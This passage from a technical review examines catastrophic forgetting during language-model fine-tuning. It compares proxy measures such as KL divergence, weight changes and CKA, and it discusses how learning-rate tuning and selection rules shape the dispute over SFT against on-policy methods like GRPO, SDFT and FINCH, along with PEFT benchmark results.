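In the language-model experiments, which used a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the quadratic curve had an R² of 0.71. The typical prediction error is therefore √(1 − 0.71), or 54%, of the spread in forgetting between runs. If that spread has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the errors have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and about 95% of predictions are within 5.3 points of the measured value. With an R² of 0.96, about 95% would be within 2 points.

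A curve with an R² of 0.71 can distinguish a run that lost 15 points from one that lost 2. It is much less reliable for choosing between similar runs. If the predicted losses of two runs differ by 3 points, the one with the lower predicted loss will have forgotten less only about 78% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show that the scatter is noise. Some of it may come from real differences between tasks or training settings.

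The relation was weaker in later tests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.52 between KL and losses on non-target tasks across all models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the variation. Estimating KL from 100 examples probably added noise, and combining several models makes the test harder than fitting a curve to one. But a developer with a new model faces the same difficulty, since a curve fitted to another model may not apply.

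*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relation between KL divergence and forgetting on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. After training on the KUP dataset, a larger KL divergence was associated with more forgetting in instruction following and mathematics. After training on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation with forgetting in instruction following was often negative. Each correlation came from only six results, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. These results cast doubt on a general law but can't rule out a moderate relation.

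Some researchers already use KL to measure forgetting. *GFT* (2026), which introduces a new training method, reports KL alongside benchmark scores, and SFT did the most damage by both measures. However, the new method also improved the model's score on science and engineering questions. KL can't show such an improvement because it increases with any change, good or bad.

A small KL divergence on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a small change on others. For instance, InstructGPT's KL penalty on customers' prompts didn't prevent the model from getting worse at French translation.

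### Changes in the weights

Comparing weights is even simpler because it requires no text, but the size of the change is a poor measure of the damage. In the two-weight model from the first section, moving the weights to (3, −1) is a larger change than moving them to (3, 1), but only the move to (3, 1) ruins performance on the old task.

Watts and colleagues give an approximation that explains this:

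forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

The curvature measures how sharply the pretraining loss bends upward in the direction the weights moved. After long pretraining, the loss is near a minimum and its slope is close to zero, so the curvature determines most of the increase in loss. In the two-weight model, the old task's loss has zero curvature in the direction (3, −1). The approximation holds only for small changes to the weights.

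The atomic-force models show the same thing in practice. Training with a lower learning rate moved the weights about as far as EWC did but caused much more forgetting. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of SevenNet-0, its accuracy on the pretraining sample began to fall rapidly at a noise level of 0.01. With the same total noise but less of it on the most sensitive weights, the model tolerated a level of 0.1.

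Accounting for sensitivity helps, but not enough to make weight changes a good predictor. In the parity experiment, the plain sum of weight changes had an R² of 0.34. Weighting the changes by their estimated importance to the old task raised it to 0.58, still far below the 0.96 for KL.

Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would let a developer stop a damaging run early. They tracked the sum of the absolute weight changes, the square root of the sum of their squares and the largest single change, each in absolute terms and relative to the original weights. They also tracked the loss on the new task. None of these measures differed noticeably between runs that caused catastrophic forgetting and runs that did not. They did not list KL among their measures, so their result isn't evidence against it.

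Huang and colleagues looked at the pattern of the weight change instead of its size. They split each original matrix into components ordered by strength and calculated how much fine-tuning had changed each one. They then smoothed these changes by replacing each value with the mean of five neighboring ones. Their fluctuation score is the average gap between the smoothed and unsmoothed values, so it is high when fine-tuning changed some components much more than their neighbors. Across 76 models trained with SFT, the correlation between the models' ranks on this score and their ranks on forgetting was 0.33, which is too weak to choose between runs.

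### Changes in internal activations

A change in the weights affects a task only if the task's inputs activate the part that changed. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured

drift = average of ‖ΔW h‖² / ‖W₀ h‖²

where h is a layer's input in the starting model, W₀ its original weight matrix and ΔW the change. The drift is the size of the change in the layer's output, relative to the original output. Its correlation with forgetting was only 0.35 across 68 models. Orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates weight matrices, had more than six times as much drift as LoRA on average but caused less forgetting.

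A rotation can move every activation (the numbers a layer passes on) without changing how the activations for different inputs relate to each other. Suppose two inputs have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning turns them into (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both have moved a long way, but they are still the same length and at right angles. Such a change is harmless if later layers compensate for it. The next three measures ignore rotations that affect all inputs equally:

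| Measure | Calculation | Correlation with forgetting | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes residual | Rotate the new activations to match the old ones as closely as possible, then measure the remaining difference | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gram distortion | Compute the similarity between each pair of activations before and after, then measure the change | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Linear CKA | Score the overall similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same structure | −0.76 | −0.71 |

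CKA correlates negatively with forgetting because a higher score means less change. It tracked forgetting best, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The correlations use 160 measurements from only 20 models, taken at eight places in each. PiSSA also had far more distortion and forgetting than the other methods, and such an outlier can strengthen a correlation considerably. The measures could rank more similar methods incorrectly. In one layer, for example, LoRA had a larger Procrustes residual than full fine-tuning (0.181 compared with 0.164) and a lower CKA score, but its models forgot slightly less.

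Huang and colleagues' measures also have a practical limitation, which is that they avoid grading the answers but still require the test questions. Huang and colleagues recorded the activations while the models processed the questions in the retention suite.

Shenfeld and colleagues used random paragraphs from Wikipedia to measure how much fine-tuning had changed a model. On a measure related to CKA, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although both models had reached similar accuracy on the new task. The method with the higher similarity also had the higher retention score, but a comparison of two methods can't show how well the measure would rank many runs.

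### Using proxies to reduce testing

In principle, a very small KL could replace a test. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the KL over whole answers averages K on some set of prompts, accuracy on those prompts can change by at most √(K/2) when the model samples at temperature 1. To guarantee a change of no more than 1 percentage point, K must be 0.0002 or less, which is about one millionth per token for answers of 200 tokens. The guarantee covers only the kind of prompts on which the developer measured KL, and few useful fine-tuning runs are likely to meet this limit on a broad set of prompts.

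With larger changes, a developer needs retention scores to learn how much retention loss a given KL indicates. Someone with 20 training runs could test five that cover a wide range of KL and plot the results. If the points lie close to a curve, the developer can discard the runs with the highest predicted retention losses and test only the rest. If the points are as inconsistent as the BioASQ results, KL is no help for that model and task. A large rise in the loss on recent text is a good reason to investigate a run, but a flat loss is weak evidence that the model still follows instructions.

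There is better evidence for using a few real tests as a shortcut than for using any of these numbers. Joshi and colleagues chose the same settings with their three-test suite as with all nine tests, and even the worst of their 23 candidate sets lowered the combined target and retention result by less than 1.4 percentage points. The model chosen for release still needs the full suite, because a single KL or loss figure can't show whether the model has become worse at arithmetic or stopped refusing harmful requests.

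## Tuning, trade-off curves and the dispute over on-policy training

How much a model forgets depends on the training settings as well as the method. The learning rate matters most. At a rate of zero the model learns nothing and forgets nothing, and at a very high rate it can lose most of what it knew. Comparing one training run per method can't show which method forgets less, because a different learning rate might reverse the result. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that SFT damages old abilities while on-policy training preserves them, but a paper from November 2026 attributes much of that difference to the settings used for SFT.

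### Steps, batches and passes

A training run changes the weights once per batch of examples. The number of changes, or steps, is

steps = examples × passes through the data / batch size

Most of the studies below use the same collection of chemistry questions. With 2,674 training examples, two passes take 334 steps with a batch size of 16 but only 84 with a batch size of 64. A run with a low learning rate and small batches can learn as much as one with a high learning rate and large batches, because it takes more steps.

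Joshi and colleagues varied these settings on Qwen2.5-7B. Raising the learning rate improved the target score up to a point but also increased forgetting. Below the rate at which forgetting became severe, batches of 16 usually matched or beat larger ones on the target task without extra forgetting. A third pass at a low rate helped a little, but less than two passes at a higher rate. Severe forgetting began early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it.

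### Trade-off curves and selection rules

Suppose the tax firm from the first section tries two new methods, each at three learning rates. The table gives the change in the target score and then the change in retention, both in percentage points.

| Learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +12, −1 | +8, 0 |
| Medium | +20, −4 | +17, −2 |
| High | +22, −14 | +23, −9 |

With one run per method, the firm could conclude that either method forgets more, depending on the rates it chose. If it ran A at the low rate and B at the high one, B would seem to forget nine times as much as A. If it swapped the rates, A would lose 14 points and B would lose none.

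To draw the trade-off curve, the firm plots all six runs and removes any run that another one beats on both scores. This removes only A's run at the high rate, because B at the same rate learned more and forgot less. The other five form the curve and alternate between the two methods, so neither method is better throughout. A real comparison needs many runs, with a similar number for each method because every extra run is another chance of a lucky result.

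The firm can release only one model, so it also needs a rule for choosing a run. One rule is to choose the run with the best target score and ignore retention. The other two come from Joshi and colleagues. Their main rule is to choose the run with the best sum of target gain and retention change. Their alternative is to set a forgetting budget, the largest acceptable drop in retention, and choose the run with the best target gain within it.

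| Rule | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best target score | +22, −14 | +23, −9 | B |
| Best sum | +20, −4 (sum 16) | +17, −2 (sum 15) | A |
| Budget of 3 pp | +12, −1 | +17, −2 | B |
| Budget of 5 pp | +20, −4 | +17, −2 | A |

The sum gives a point of target accuracy the same weight as a point of average retention. If the firm counted retention twice, A's best total would be 12 and B's would be 13, so B would win. The average also weights its nine categories equally, so a one-point gain on the target task makes up for a nine-point loss in any single category. In an earlier example, a model's refusal score fell from 90% to 45%, which lowered the average by 5 pp. If that model gained 6 pp on tax questions, it would have a higher sum than the untrained one.

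A budget avoids weighing the two scores against each other, but someone still has to set the limit. With a limit of 3 pp, a loss of 2.9 pp doesn't count against a method, while a loss of 3.1 pp rules it out.

### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. For SFT, they searched 80 combinations of five learning rates, four batch sizes, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two passes through the data. For reinforcement learning, they searched ten combinations. They kept the runs within 2 accuracy points of the trade-off curve and fitted an exponential function to them.

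As the target score rose, retention fell with SFT but hardly changed with reinforcement learning. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small target gain with SFT came with a sharp drop in retention. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some old abilities at moderate target scores but lost them quickly near the highest scores. Reinforcement learning also preserved more in a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, which learned to pick up a can and then had to open and close drawers.

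Shenfeld and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on the model's own answers or because it also lowers the probability of wrong ones. They tested two more methods on the chemistry task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers, and its results resembled those of reinforcement learning. The other, SimPO, trained on right and wrong answers from outside sources, and its results resembled those of SFT. They concluded that the source of the answers mattered, and attributed its effect to the smaller KL divergence that on-policy training produces.

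Four Princeton researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target number. The training answers for SFT came from a larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a common algorithm. The table shows the gain on the target task and the average change on the other tasks for the larger two of the four trained models.

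| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +25.2, −27.8 | +11.1, −38.5 | +25.5, −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +18.4, −3.4 | +14.6, +0.2 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | +24.2, −5.6 | +9.4, −14.6 | +10.4, −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | +17.0, −0.2 | +8.4, −0.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

The Princeton group then looked for the cause. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval. A simpler form of reinforcement learning learned less than GRPO and forgot about as little. SFT on correct answers the starting model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, SFT reached a similar or better target score with mild or no forgetting. Training answers can therefore be slightly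 out of date and still protect old abilities.

A simulation illustrates their explanation with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT penalizes a model for giving low probability to any training answer, and the simulated model covered those answers partly by taking probability from the old curve. The model's overlap with that curve fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning shifted the new curve and left the old one mostly intact. With a lower learning rate, the simulated SFT kept the old curve but failed to learn the new task.

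They tried only two learning rates for SFT in this simulation, so it gives little evidence about the rates between them. Their check on real models has the same weakness. When they lowered the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ for SFT on the starting model's own answers, the model forgot less but did not reach the same target score, even after ten passes instead of two. They don't report combining a lower rate with smaller batches.

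### Self-distillation from worked answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose an on-policy method that needs only example answers. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the same model as teacher and student. The student sees only the question. The teacher also sees an example answer, along with an instruction to write a response of its own. The student writes an answer, and at each position in it, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's:

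loss = Σ KL(teacher's next-token probabilities, student's next-token probabilities)

The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. After each step, the teacher's new weights are (1 − α) times its old weights plus α times the student's weights, where α is a small number such as 0.01.

The method needs a teacher that is both correct and close to the starting model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them as the teacher, when it saw an example answer. The perfect score is unsurprising because the example contains the right tool call, but the teacher's reasoning was also sound in the 50 cases the researchers read. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

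Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained the model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions. SDFT was the only method they tested that improved the target score without a significant loss of old abilities. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, SDFT largely preserved its ability on the earlier ones, while under SFT the model lost its ability on each task once training on the next began. On tool use, training on answers that the teacher had generated in advance worked better than SFT but worse than SDFT.

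SDFT also taught new facts better than SFT. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the SDFT model answered 89% of test questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% for the SFT model. On questions that needed the facts but did not mention them directly, the SDFT model scored 98% and the SFT model 80%.

But SDFT needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On the chemistry task, it did worse than SFT when the model had 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. It was also hard to use SDFT to teach a model a very different way of writing, such as explicit step-by-step reasoning. This may partly explain why it did so badly on meeting summaries in the TRACE results described earlier. By the researchers' own estimate, SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long.

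They tried several settings for each competing method and reported the one with the best validation score on the target task. This selection rule is the most important detail for the dispute because, as the tax example showed, it can select a run that forgets a great deal for a small extra gain.

By September 2026, Lambert's textbook had sections on *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*. *Learning without Overwriting*, a theory paper from October 2026, also supports the on-policy account. It models reasoning as paths through a graph. It proves that continued SFT drives the probability of old correct paths toward zero where they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation changes only a small part of the graph. The theorem is about continued training, so it does not rule out that a short run at a low learning rate could learn the task before losing much of the old ability.

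### The challenge from lower learning rates

Jiacheng Lin and colleagues had already defended SFT in a paper published at ICLR 2026. According to Joshi and colleagues, the paper showed that a smaller learning rate can reduce the loss of general abilities while keeping a comparable target score. Joshi and colleagues extended this work by revisiting the experiments that had favored on-policy training and changing only the learning rate and batch size for SFT.

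Two SFT runs on the tool-use task from the SDFT paper used different learning rates and batch sizes. The run with the better tool-use score used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, and the other used 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16. The second run scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use, a difference of one problem on the 97-problem test, but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. On IFEval, the first run scored 40.1% and the second 69.9%, compared with 73.3% before training.

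SDFT's best-matching run lost 0.6 points of retention. The first SFT run lost 10.7 points and the second lost 1.4, so most of SDFT's apparent advantage on this task came from the settings used for SFT.

The same change also worked when Joshi and colleagues trained a model first on chemistry and then on tool use. With SFT at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in both stages, the model reached 64.3% on tool use but lost much of its chemistry ability. When they lowered the rate to 10⁻⁵ and halved the batch size in the second stage, the model learned tool use and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as it did with SDFT.

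They also reran four of the experiments from *Retaining by Doing*. They reproduced the severe forgetting with the original settings and eliminated most of it by changing those settings.

| Model and target task | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
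| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

On MMLU the new settings improved both scores, so the original settings weren't good choices even for the target task. But by Joshi and colleagues' own sum, GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, is still ahead of SFT in three of the four rows. It leads by 2.9 points for the larger model on IFEval and by 5.1 points for the smaller one on MMLU. Its third lead, 0.6 points, is well within the variation between runs. Joshi and colleagues also gave GRPO only one setting per experiment, so the comparison may now favor SFT.

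The learning rate originally used for the larger models is uncertain. *Retaining by Doing* gives 5 × 10⁻⁶, but Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the released training script. The Princeton group probably used the higher rate, since it produced gains and losses close to the published ones, whereas 5 × 10⁻⁶ with smaller batches caused hardly any forgetting on IFEval.

They left out Countdown because the released SFT answers contain no reasoning, so the Llama model's large loss after Countdown training may come partly from learning to give bare answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 in a test of chat answers fell from 41.6% to zero after that training.

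### One comparison under several rules

Joshi and colleagues then ran a full comparison of SFT and SDFT on chemistry, tool use and the bar exam. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT, and 42 for SDFT because they also varied α. They repeated every run with three seeds. They chose settings on one set of questions and reported scores on another, except on tool use, where the test was too small to divide. The table gives the target gain and the retention change in the nine categories.

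| Task and method | Chosen by best sum | Chosen by target score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | +34.6, −1.4 | +36.8, −8.5 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | +37.0, −3.2 | +38.3, −6.4 |
| Tool use, SFT | +28.5, −2.8 | +28.5, −2.8 |
| Tool use, SDFT | +28.5, −2.1 | +28.5, −2.1 |
| Bar exam, SFT | +23.3, −9.9 | +23.3, −9.9 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | +26.7, −5.4 | +26.8, −8.5 |

On chemistry, choosing by target score alone raised SFT's target score by 2.2 percentage points but lowered its retention by 7.1. A developer would prefer that trade only if they valued a point of retention at less than a third of a point of target score. SDFT also had to be tuned with retention in mind. On the bar exam, choosing by target score alone raised its target score by 0.1 points and lowered its retention by 3.1.

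On tool use, both rules picked the same settings, so ignoring retention did no harm. A developer can't know in advance whether that will be true of a given task.

A forgetting budget gives a different picture. These are the best target gains within each budget:

| Task | Method | Budget of 2 pp | Budget of 3 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 31.2 | 36.0 |
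| Tool use | SFT | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 8.6 | 18.5 |

On chemistry, SFT is ahead of SDFT with the smaller budget, and the two are level with the larger one. On the bar exam, SDFT is slightly ahead with a budget of 2 pp and far ahead with 3 pp, where it gains 18.5 points compared with 7.3 for SFT. With a budget of 10 pp, both methods could use the settings with their best target scores, and the gap would be about 3.5 points. Reporting only the 3 pp result would make SDFT look much stronger than reporting only the 2 pp result.

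The results for Qwen2.5-14B were similar. On chemistry, SFT gained about 3 points less than SDFT but also lost less retention (1.3 points against 3.1). On the bar exam, SDFT gained nearly 5 points more than SFT and forgot less.

### How much of the on-policy advantage remains

These results refute the claim that SFT must forget badly to learn well, but on-policy training still had advantages. SDFT did better on the bar exam with both model sizes and was less sensitive to the learning rate. The range of rates between mild and severe forgetting was wider with SDFT on all three tasks, and SDFT forgot less at very high rates. This lower sensitivity helps a developer who can do only a few runs, although Joshi and colleagues put the training cost of SDFT at 1.9 times that of SFT.

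The experiments on the source of the answers are also still relevant. In *Retaining by Doing*, having the model write new answers for each pass reduced forgetting, even though the training was otherwise ordinary SFT. On-policy answers and lower learning rates could both protect old abilities, and a developer can use either or both.

The results in *RL's Razor* are harder to blame on poor tuning than those in the other two papers. Its SFT search included a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16, the setting that worked so well for Joshi and colleagues on tool use, and it compared trade-off curves rather than runs chosen by target score. In a further chemistry test, Shenfeld and colleagues found that models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights still lost old abilities when SFT brought them to a high target score. Joshi and colleagues used the same kind of chemistry questions and the same 7B model,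 but found a loss of only 1.4 points. The two studies used somewhat different retention suites, and a loss on one suite can look smaller on another. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the experiments in *RL's Razor*, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing as much SFT forgetting as the SDFT paper reported, even when they chose settings by target score alone, and they don't know why. The SDFT researchers told them the learning rate from their sequence experiment and confirmed the direction of the KL divergence in the loss, but this didn't resolve the disagreement about SFT.

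All of these language-model experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, mostly from 2024. The results may differ for much larger models.

### Finding a good setting with four runs

Testing 21 settings for every task is expensive, even with the three-category suite described earlier. Joshi and colleagues propose a shorter search for SFT, which works as follows:

1. Take the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate on the list.
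2. If retention falls by more than 2 pp, try the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, try the middle of the higher ones. Continue until no rates are left to try.
3. Take the run with the best sum and repeat it with the next larger batch size. If the sum improves, search the learning rates again with that batch size. If not, stop.

With seven learning rates, the second step ends after three runs, and testing the larger batch adds a fourth. The larger batch did not help on any of the three tasks, so the search used four runs instead of 21. It found the same setting as the full search on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam its sum was 2.72 percentage points lower than the full search's.

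The failure follows from the 2 pp limit. The best SFT setting for the bar exam used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and gained 23.3 points while losing 9.9 points of retention. The search starts at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and tries only lower rates if that run loses more than 2 points. That must have happened here, so the search never tried 5 × 10⁻⁵. The search is therefore reliable when a good setting with little forgetting exists, but it can miss the best sum when learning the task requires a larger loss. This would not matter to a developer with a strict limit on forgetting, because the missed setting would exceed that limit anyway.

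Joshi and colleagues tested the search on results they already had, from the same tasks they had used to arrive at small batches and low learning rates, so its success on a new task or model is less certain than two perfect results out of three might imply.

### Testing a new method by the same standard

The dispute gives readers reason to ask, when a new method is said to reduce forgetting, whether the competing methods were also tuned to reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% less forgetting with its method, FINCH, than with standard SFT.

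FINCH leaves the SFT loss unchanged but sets a new learning rate at every step:

learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss)

FINCH divides the base learning rate by the square root of the loss, up to a fixed maximum rate. A loss of 4 halves the base rate, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it. The model therefore takes small steps early, when the new material is unfamiliar, and larger ones later. Prashant and colleagues derive this rule from a limit on how much one step can damage old abilities. The damage depends on how far the weights move, which is the learning rate times the size of the gradient (how steeply the loss changes as the weights change). The gradient can be no larger than a constant times the square root of the loss, so dividing the rate by that square root keeps the limit the same at every step. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW, which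 rescales the gradients, so the evidence for FINCH has to come from the experiments.

They tested FINCH on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with three target tasks: facts about invented authors, chemistry, and following instructions in Galician. They measured retention on four benchmarks. For nearly all the competing methods, including standard SFT and LoRA, they chose the run with the best target score. The 93% comes from this comparison. Across the six combinations of model and task, standard SFT lost a total of 61.9 points and FINCH lost 3.9.

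But they also included a version of SFT tuned for retention. Because Lin and colleagues had given no general rule for choosing a small learning rate, they took the largest rate that lost less than 2 pp on validation questions. This version lost a total of only 4.9 points, so FINCH's reduction in forgetting falls from 93% to about 20%. FINCH's real advantage over it is on the target tasks:

| Task and model | SFT, best target score | SFT, 2 pp budget | FINCH |
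|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, Qwen | 83.5, −9.6 | 65.8, −1.5 | 83.3, +0.1 |
| Invented authors, Llama | 83.3, −9.0 | 69.5, −1.4 | 84.3, −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen | 62.5, −10.9 | 56.7, +0.6 | 65.0, −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama | 55.8, −9.6 | 51.7, −0.1 | 56.7, +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen | 89.0, −14.3 | 77.5, −0.7 | 90.0, −2.4 |
| Galician, Llama | 97.0, −8.5 | 94.0, −1.8 | 98.5, −0.5 |

Each cell gives the target score, then the retention change. FINCH's target score is 4.5 to 17.5 points higher than the retention-tuned SFT's in all six rows. This is good evidence for the method and also limits the case for low learning rates. For learning new facts, a low fixed rate lost 14 to 18 points of target accuracy, far more than the single tool-use problem lost in Joshi and colleagues' example.

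The comparison still has gaps. With Qwen on chemistry, the retention-tuned SFT ended slightly above its starting retention score, so it had not used its budget, and a learning rate between two of those on the list might have scored higher. Prashant and colleagues report no SFT run chosen by the best sum. Such a run could fall between the two SFT columns. The only other competing method they report adjusting for retention is STM, which skips the tokens the model finds hardest. They kept its threshold low because higher ones improved the target score but caused about as much forgetting as standard SFT. They say they chose FINCH's base rate by grid search but don't give the selection rule, so readers can't tell whether FINCH was tuned for retention when most of its competitors were not. They also report no measure of variation between training runs, which matters most for the smaller differences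 in score.

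## How benchmarks rank parameter-efficient methods on both results

Three comparisons of PEFT methods measure retention as well as target performance. One from 2024 compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, PEFT-Arena from May 2026 covers ten PEFT methods, and Hugging Face runs a public comparison of the methods in its library. As a comparison includes more methods, it gets harder to tune each one fairly and to present the results.

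### LoRA and full fine-tuning in 2024

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on either code or mathematics. In some runs, they continued its pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In others, they trained it on question-answer pairs for one to 16 passes through the data. They searched for a good learning rate for each method separately and trained LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

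The target scores came from HumanEval and GSM8K. The retention score was the average of the three multiple-choice tests listed earlier, on which guessing gives about 33%. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of HumanEval and scored 54.5% on retention. With LoRA at rank 256, the model solved 22.4% and scored 61.7% on retention.

These four numbers don't show which method is better, because with LoRA the model forgot less but also learned less. To compare models that learned about the same amount, Biderman and colleagues plotted retention against target score for every length of training. For example, full fine-tuning reached 21.8% on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, about the same score LoRA reached after 20 billion. At the same HumanEval score, the fully fine-tuned models seemed to have forgotten more than the LoRA models.

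Training on the mathematical web pages gave the opposite result. Full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on GSM8K and LoRA only 20.3%, yet late in training their retention scores were almost the same, at 61.3% and 61.6%. The web pages were mostly ordinary English sentences, which may be why neither method caused much forgetting.

Training on questions and answers led to a similar split between code and mathematics. On code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's best HumanEval score (49.8% against 49.7%) and forgot less. On mathematics, the two methods' curves were close, with full fine-tuning slightly ahead. Biderman and colleagues concluded, with caveats, that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

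Later work has narrowed the gap in learning between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. LoRA falls behind when a dataset exceeds its capacity, which fits the 2024 results on billions of tokens.

### PEFT-Arena ranks six methods twice

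Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 50,000 mathematics solutions or 23,000 medical examples. The mathematics target score is the average of three tests of increasing difficulty, and the medical target score is the average of eleven tests. The retention score is the average of IFEval, Natural Questions and BIG-Bench Hard. They group methods by the number of weights trained, so that a method doesn't rank higher just because it trains more weights.

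The table shows the Qwen model's results after SFT on mathematics with the six methods that train roughly 20 million weights. Before training, the model had a target score of 35.30% and a retention score of 46.97%.

| Method | What it trains | Target score | Rank | Retention score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | Rotations of the weight matrices | 46.93% | 1 | 44.37% | 1 |
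| PiSSA | The strongest components of each matrix | 44.53% | 2 | 24.78% | 6 |
| MiLoRA | The weakest components of each matrix | 42.60% | 3 | 37.62% | 5 |
| LoRA | An added low-rank matrix | 42.47% | 4 | 39.22% | 4 |
| DoRA | Like LoRA, but with size and direction separate | 42.33% | 5 | 40.25% | 3 |
| KeepLoRA | Like LoRA, but away from the strongest components | 40.53% | 6 | 43.75% | 2 |

Orthogonal fine-tuning ranks first on both target score and retention score, and the other five methods rank in exactly the opposite order on the two. The model lost almost half of its retention score with PiSSA, which would look like a good choice on target score alone. Hugging Face's LoRA documentation describes PiSSA as converging faster than LoRA and reaching better performance, but doesn't mention retention.

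PiSSA's design suggests why it might do so much damage. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of components in order of strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here each σ is a component's strength, and u and v are its output and input directions. LoRA adds a new matrix that starts at zero. PiSSA instead trains the strongest components and freezes the rest, so every training step changes the parts of the matrix that contribute most to the output.

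The order of MiLoRA, LoRA and DoRA in the middle of the target ranking means little, because their scores are within 0.3 percentage points of each other. One of the three mathematics tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, and the tests count equally, so a single AIME24 problem changes the average by 1.1 points.

### Other sizes, subjects and models

Of the 18 SFT models trained from Qwen on mathematics, only four are on the trade-off curve. Full fine-tuning has the best target score (50.63%) but retains 34.22%. VeRA, which trains small scaling vectors around fixed random matrices, has the best retention score (47.25%) but a target score of 39.43%. The other two models use orthogonal fine-tuning with different block sizes, which set how many weights the method trains. Orthogonal fine-tuning with blocks of 32, the version in the table, beats LoRA on both scores at all four ranks.

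That advantage shrinks when both methods train about twice as many weights. With blocks of 64, orthogonal fine-tuning scored 46.23% on the target and 35.97% on retention, compared with 44.87% and 34.91% for LoRA at rank 16. Most of the lost retention comes from Natural Questions, which asks for short facts. Orthogonal fine-tuning scored 24.7% on that test with blocks of 32 but 2.8% with blocks of 64.

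On medicine, KeepLoRA had the best retention of the six methods, at 47.09%, but its target score was slightly below the starting model's. PiSSA came last on both scores. Its target score fell by 20 points, so a developer would have rejected it on medical accuracy alone.

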